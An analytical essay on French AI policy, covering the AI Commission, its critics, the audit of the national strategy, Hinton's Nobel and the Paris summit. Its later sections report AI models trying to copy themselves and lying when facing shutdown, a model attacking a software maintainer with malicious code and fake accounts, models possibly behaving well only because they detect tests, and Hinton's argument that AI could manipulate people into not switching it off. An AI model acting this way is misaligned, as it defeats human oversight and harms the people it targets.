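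- A coalition of countries would found a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. A separate international fund would spend 500 million euros a year on AI in the public interest.

Bouverot told the hearing that the Commission wanted a platform where authors and other rights holders could negotiate with AI companies, collectively if necessary. The proposal was directly relevant to newspapers, and Le Monde had already negotiated on its own.

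### The counter-report

A counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), attacked the Commission's treatment of risk. Fourteen experts and five organisations backed it. They accused the Commission of passing over loss of control and biological and cyber risks without giving reasons, and said that members such as LeCun, Mensch and O had interests at stake.

The charge goes too far on biological risk, where the Commission did offer an argument, though a limited one. It wrote that generative AI did not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did, and it cited a 2024 experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. But RAND had studied only biological attacks, and only with the models of the time, so its experiment could not settle the matter for chemical weapons or for later models.

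The critics were right about cyber risk. The Commission saw "nothing to suggest" that AI would permanently shift the balance between criminals and defenders, provided the defenders mastered it too. It cited no evidence, only a comparison with bank robbers who started using cars a century ago. Its conclusion also depends heavily on defenders keeping up, and hospitals and town halls may be much slower to adopt new defences than criminals are to adopt new tools. At the hearing, Senator Pascale Gruny raised this worry about local authorities, which already suffer regular attacks.

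Loss of control is harder to judge. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission began its chapter on whether to be afraid of AI with warnings of human extinction, and discussed whether to prepare for an AI "smarter than us" in a separate two-page chapter. But the reason it gave in the chapter on fear for not being alarmed was that no AI could yet surpass people at every task, let alone threaten humanity. The people who gave these warnings were mostly worried about future systems, so the limits of AI in 2024 do not address their concern. The Commission added that such prospects were hypothetical and might never materialise, and recalled the old fear that the speed of trains would blind their passengers. It also reported a poll in which 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, and treated it as another example of the anxiety that new technologies cause.

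The Commission was careless in citing the warnings about AI. It describes a declaration that ranked the danger of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which asked for a pause in training the most powerful models. The comparison comes from a different statement, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023.

The Commission still called for vigilance about extreme risks, and it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new dangers early. These measures, together with binding international standards, were a good part of what people worried about loss of control were asking for, though the Commission asked for them with less urgency and mostly for other reasons.

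Mensch, O and LeCun did have interests in what the Commission recommended. Mensch ran Mistral, O held shares in it and had lobbied for it, and LeCun worked for Meta. Both companies published open-weight models, and the Commission recommended support for developers of open AI models. Mistral also stood to gain from the fund and from a tax credit on rented computing power.

Other recommendations went against these companies' interests. The members wanted France to enforce the AI Act's rules on disclosing training data, though in the simplest possible way, even though Mensch had objected to revealing business secrets. They also warned that three American cloud companies were tying their services to American AI, barely two weeks after Mistral had agreed to sell its own models through one of the three. The recommendations represented "a majority consensus", but the Commission did not identify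 who disagreed in its account of its method, so it is impossible to tell how far the three men shaped them. The Commission could easily have addressed this by publishing declarations of interest beside the members' names.

Nobody at the hearing asked the chairs about loss of control or members' interests. Bouverot spoke of social and environmental risks and said France should not repeat its mistake with social networks, whose dangers it had noticed late. Asked about deepfakes, she pointed to watermarks, penalties for fraud and public education. She regretted that the Commission had not dealt better with the environment. The report comes closest to addressing members' interests when it says that they served in a personal capacity, debated openly and worked independently of government and Parliament, but it does not say that they were independent of companies.

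### What France carried out

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's court of auditors, reviews the national AI strategy since 2018. For 2023 to 2025, the state budgeted 1,055 million euros, a third less than it had announced in 2021. By the end of June 2025, it had committed 830 million and paid out 289 million.

That budget is about 350 million a year, or 7% of what the Commission wanted. The comparison is rough, because ministers had planned this phase before the Commission reported, and the total leaves out AI spending from other budgets. But the Commission had asked for a new strategy by mid-2024, and Macron didn't announce the next phase until the Paris summit in February 2025.

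The state gave 65% of the budget to research and specialised higher education and 1%, or ten million euros, to helping companies adopt AI, although the official aim of this phase was to spread AI through the economy. The main scheme for companies, IA Booster, had mixed results, and the government did not renew its funding.

Outside the specialist courses, the Cour des comptes found that France was still behind in adapting schools, universities and adult education to AI. An official mission estimated in July 2025 that universities would need 300 to 500 million euros over five years, but no budget provided the money. No money from the strategy went to AI in public services after 2023. An early assistant for staff at public advice centres gave poor answers and did not reliably trace its sources. Health data projects still needed case-by-case authorisation, which could take more than six months,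 despite the change the Commission had wanted.

France did better at making AI. It had one company developing generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten within months. The number of AI start-ups doubled after 2021 to more than 1,000, and they raised nearly two billion euros in 2024. France climbed from 13th to fifth place in the Global AI Index in the year to September 2025. It also created Inesia, a public institute for evaluating AI, which at least partly met the Commission's request for the means to test advanced systems.

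So the danger that France would have no AI industry receded, while the state did much less about the danger that companies and workers would be slow to use AI. The Commission had expected most of the measurable gain to come from use. Similarly, about a third of the recommendations in the previous expert report, by the mathematician Cédric Villani in 2018, were still largely unimplemented in 2025.

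Citing a Microsoft study, the auditors also noted that France was among the five countries where AI use was most widespread, partly because people had taken it up through informal channels. The French evidently did not need a state programme to start using chatbots. But a company gains much less when employees use them on their own initiative than when it reorganises its work around AI, and the Commission had counted on that slower reorganisation when it compared AI with electricity.

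## Hinton's Nobel Prize and the Paris summit: did loss of control belong on the agenda?

In March 2024 the French AI Commission treated human extinction caused by AI as a hypothesis that might never come true. Seven months later Geoffrey Hinton, who takes that hypothesis seriously, won the Nobel Prize in Physics. By then Anne Bouverot, the Commission's co-chair, was preparing the Paris AI Action Summit as Macron's envoy. The summit's agenda would leave out the possibility of AI escaping human control.

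### The work behind the prize

On 8 October 2024 the Nobel committee honoured John Hopfield and Hinton for discoveries that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible. These networks are made of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and the strength of the connections between units can be adjusted.

In 1982 Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, described a network that could restore a complete memory from a part of it. He took the idea from the physics of disordered materials. Each unit i has a value s_i of +1 or −1, w_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and the whole network has an energy:

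E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

Hopfield set the connections so that the stored patterns had low energy. The network starts from a damaged pattern and flips units one at a time, whenever a flip lowers the energy. It stops when no flip would lower the energy further, normally at the stored pattern most like the damaged one.

Hinton, David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski added randomness and learning in 1985. Their Boltzmann machine visits a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where a higher "temperature" T means more randomness. Training adjusts the connections until the machine's most frequent states resemble the training examples. The machine can then produce new examples, so ENS's *Prix Nobel de physique 2024* counts it among the very first generative models. Today's language models learn by backpropagation, another method Hinton helped develop. It traces a network's error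 back from output to input and adjusts every connection along the way.

Hopfield's work in physics also gave him a reason to worry about AI. RTHK's *Scientists sound AI alarm after winning Physics Nobel* (2024) reports that he called recent advances in the field "very unnerving". He explained that when many parts interact, the whole may behave in ways nobody intended and may hide something unwanted. This could happen even if AI were no more intelligent than people.

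### Hinton's argument

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told reporters after the announcement that he would do the same work again, but feared it might lead to systems that take control. His remarks that day, which the Jersey Evening Post (2024) quotes, together with earlier interviews, give this argument:

- Quite a few good researchers expect AI to become more intelligent than people within the next 20 years.
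- Less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones.
- AI that is more intelligent than people may therefore take control from them.
- Nobody knows a method that guarantees safety, so companies should do more research on it now.

The weakest step in the argument is from intelligence to control. Ministers direct civil servants who know far more than they do, because ministers have the law, the budget and the power of appointment on their side. But civil servants are not vastly more capable than ministers, and they depend on their salaries. No precedent fits AI well, and Hinton himself said only that the pattern "makes you wonder". The argument is enough to justify research, even for someone who puts the chance of a takeover at a few per cent, but it does not show that a takeover is likely.

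Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, reports why Hinton thinks a gap in intelligence between AI and people would matter. When one copy of a model learns something, all the others can have it at once, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics can only teach it slowly. Hinton also expects AI systems to be very good at manipulating people, because they will have learned from every novel and from Machiavelli. An off switch would give little protection if the AI could persuade the person in charge not to use it.

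The science writer Philip Ball feared that the prize would seem to validate what he called Hinton's "errant comments" on existential risk, since the public tends to treat Nobel winners as gurus. He was right that the prize should not validate them, because the committee assessed discoveries about neural networks, most of them decades old, not what AI will do in 20 years. The standing of other experts does not settle the matter either. Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest in computing, with Yoshua Bengio, who shares his concern, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is badly mistaken.

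### LeCun and Mensch

LeCun, who sat on the French AI Commission, called the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous" in an interview with TIME in January 2024. His main reason was that AI was nowhere near human intelligence. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), a report for the French Parliament, summarises his view that current systems had neither common sense nor any real ability to act on their own. LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and observes that the cleverest people are seldom the ones who seek power. He has compared regulating superhuman AI to regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925. Engineers made aircraft safe by improving real aircraft, and he expects AI to be made safe in the same way.

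The comparison with aircraft works if AI improves slowly and its early failures are small enough to learn from. A crash destroys one aircraft, and engineers learn from it when they build the next, but people might not get a second attempt after losing control of AI. The argument about domination is also incomplete. An AI system could resist its operators without any ambition, because being switched off would make it less likely to achieve whatever goal it had.

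Mensch made a different case to Le Monde and the radio station France Inter on 20 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just suggested an international body for AI like the one for atomic energy, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a long essay on the risks of advanced systems, including biological weapons. Mensch called such warnings "mostly distraction tactics" and said extreme risks were "still science fiction". He argued that the real danger in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies talking about extreme risks were the ones with the tools to exert it. He had already warned that a few AI assistants could form an "information oligopoly".

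The charge of distraction had already appeared in June 2024, when *Les risques de l'IA* (Pajot, 2024), a study for the French foreign policy institute Ifri, listed drawing regulators' attention to long-term risks among the strategies used in the AI debate. Pajot added that the enthusiasts and the alarmists both came out of Silicon Valley, and that many on both sides wanted to build AI with the abilities of a human brain.

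Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak, and Bengio works at a research institute in Montreal, so the reasonable distrust of companies that warn about what they are building doesn't apply to either of them. Mensch, like those companies, has a commercial interest, since fear of American influence over voters is a good reason to buy from Mistral. Mistral had also signed a promise in Seoul in 2024 to identify and manage the severe risks of its models. Three months after calling extreme risks science fiction, Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry how good those models were at finding software vulnerabilities.

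Mensch's worry about influence deserves attention whatever his motives. It also overlaps with Hinton's, because a system that can change how millions of people vote could change how they vote on controlling AI. But Mensch worries about influence by the companies that own the assistants, while Hinton fears that the systems may eventually influence people for purposes of their own.

### The rights groups in Le Monde

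In February 2025, before the summit, Le Monde published two op-eds by organisations that objected to the whole direction of AI policy. About a hundred groups, including Amnesty International and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, the French human rights league, signed one of them, *L’appel d’une centaine d’ONG*. They argued that concentrating only on possible existential risks was a decoy ("un leurre"), because AI was already harming the most vulnerable people.

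The signatories cited an algorithm at Austria's employment service that did not steer women towards computing jobs, and the French family benefits agency's profiling of its claimants. They also cited an American tool for predicting reoffending that labelled black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones, and Kenyan workers whom OpenAI had paid less than two dollars an hour to label toxic content. They considered the AI Act very imperfect on surveillance and predictive policing, and wanted binding rules written with the communities most affected.

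The LDH also belonged to Hiatus, a coalition of more than twenty organisations that went further in Le Monde's *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025), published on 6 February. Hiatus wanted drastic limits on the use of AI, and saw the AI Act as a way of promoting the market. It thought Europe could not catch up with the United States and China, so public money spent trying would be wasted. The French AI Commission began from the same gap but concluded almost the reverse, that France should spend far more.

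These harms are already happening, and governments can act on them now. That is a strong reason to put them on an agenda, but not a reason to leave loss of control off it. The hundred groups objected only to an exclusive focus on future risks, which the French organisers did not have by February 2025. The op-ed was fairer as criticism of Bletchley Park than of Paris, where the official programme covered work and the environment, though it reflected far more confidence in AI than the signatories had.

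### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government had focused its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 on the misuse of the most advanced models and loss of control over them. France and 27 other countries signed a declaration there acknowledging that catastrophic harm was possible. South Korea, which hosted the next summit in May 2024, dropped "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusion as main subjects. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, still made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

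According to AFNU (2025), five international contact groups began preparing the Paris summit in the summer of 2024. Each had one theme: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, or global governance. Safety, the purpose of the first summit, was now part of the trust theme.

In *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published in July by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Pouget (2024) attributed the change to France's position in the industry. French officials suspected that talk of extreme risk would justify rules that only the American giants could afford. The Commission had made a similar argument about an American order requiring cloud companies to report when foreigners trained powerful models on their computers. It saw the order as a way to slow foreign competitors and spy on them.

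Pouget thought openness and innovation would appeal to the many countries that were more afraid of missing out on AI than of AI itself. But he warned France against simply denying the risks. France had signed the Bletchley declaration, the AI Act already covered loss of control, and both experts and the public favoured caution. He argued that France needed its own answer to AI's dangers and would have to convince others that it was not just protecting its own companies.

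Parliament wanted the summit to move further from safety. In November Sabatou and colleagues made five proposals for it:

- The participants should formally recognise that AI policy has to cover all the issues, and give up an approach concerned only with risk. Education and digital sovereignty should join the programme.
- A single organisation, the United Nations, should oversee the world's governance of AI, in place of about ten competing projects.
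- International rules should cover every stage of the industry, from chips and energy to applications, and build on the work of the OECD and the EU.
- France should announce a European programme of cooperation on AI with at least Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain.
- A deputy and a senator should sit on the summit's steering committee.

Sabatou and colleagues described AI that surpasses human abilities as an uncertain hypothesis with a fragile scientific basis. Their full report sorts opinion into pessimists who want a moratorium or a merger of humans and machines, moderate pessimists who want preventive measures, and optimists who see no threat. They also argue that because such AI is not certain, existential risk is even less likely. That inference is correct, but it doesn't follow that the risk is small enough to ignore. If there were a 50% chance of such AI and a 10% chance that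 it then escaped control, the chance of both would be 5%, and no government would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe from a power station.

Shortly before the summit, Bouverot gave her reasons, saying of the possibility that AI might escape human control, "There's no evidence of that risk today". In her view, the British summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and the world had since moved on to practical effects. She wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. On 5 February she told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that the aim was to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She added that the more people understand AI and experiment with it, the more they see it as a practical tool with advantages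 and drawbacks (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025)).

Familiarity with a chatbot helps people judge its present faults, but not predict how a much more capable system would behave. There was also some evidence by then that models might resist control, although none could yet do so effectively. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, put models in a fictional situation where they faced shutdown. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it when questioned. None succeeded, and the researchers had designed the situation to encourage such behaviour.

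The experts whom governments had asked to assess the science reached a similar position. Their report, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025), was published the month before the summit, with an advisory panel named by thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It found broad agreement that existing AI could not cause a loss of control, and wide disagreement about the next several years. Bouverot could therefore cite a consensus only about existing AI. Bengio wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a grave danger before scientists agree on it. France's constitution has included that principle since 2005, for environmental damage.

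Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thought the organisers had downgraded safety to show companies that France would not over-regulate them. Bouverot's own account of the summit's economic aims partly supports him. She also argued, on practical grounds, that companies had already made many commitments and needed to make them consistent with each other and with existing laws. But a summit could have worked on that and still spent an afternoon on loss of control.

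### What the summit produced

About a hundred countries took part, with India as co-chair. Around sixty, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories praised the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul but did not mention loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

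France lost Britain's signature partly because the text was too weak on security, and making safety less prominent did not persuade the Americans to sign either. The participants also did not create a single international organisation to govern AI, which the French Parliament had asked for.

The money attracted more attention. On the eve of the summit, Macron had announced 109 billion euros of investment, and Le Monde remarked that sums like this suggested a race for power. France also launched a foundation for AI in the public interest, for which the committee's chairman had mentioned 2.5 billion euros over five years, about 2% of the investment total.

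### Hinton's claim and the evidence of late 2026

Hinton's warnings have become more urgent since the prize. In November 2026 he said that people might turn out to have been better off without AI, and that it could cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Loupia (2026), in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, reports that he wants someone to check models before their release. Noude (2026), in *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde*, writes that Hinton passed on a warning from a board member of the OpenAI Foundation that AI might take control within three years. Hinton was relaying someone else's forecast, which is weaker than making his own, but three years is far shorter than the 20 he spoke of in 2024.

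Evidence on the speed of AI progress now gives more support to Hinton's view. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, though, and taking control of anything important would also require judgement in situations nobody has specified.

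The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) bears more directly on control. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. LeCun said AI has no real ability to act on its own, but that description no longer fits this model.

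The incident was far from a takeover. The institute had enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards against hacking, nobody was harmed, and the model had no lasting power over anyone. But it showed that a model can identify an action as harmful and take it anyway, which makes the second step of LeCun's case, that engineers will fix such faults as they appear, the most important. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also described the scenario as a test more often, so their better conduct may come from better training or from detecting the test.
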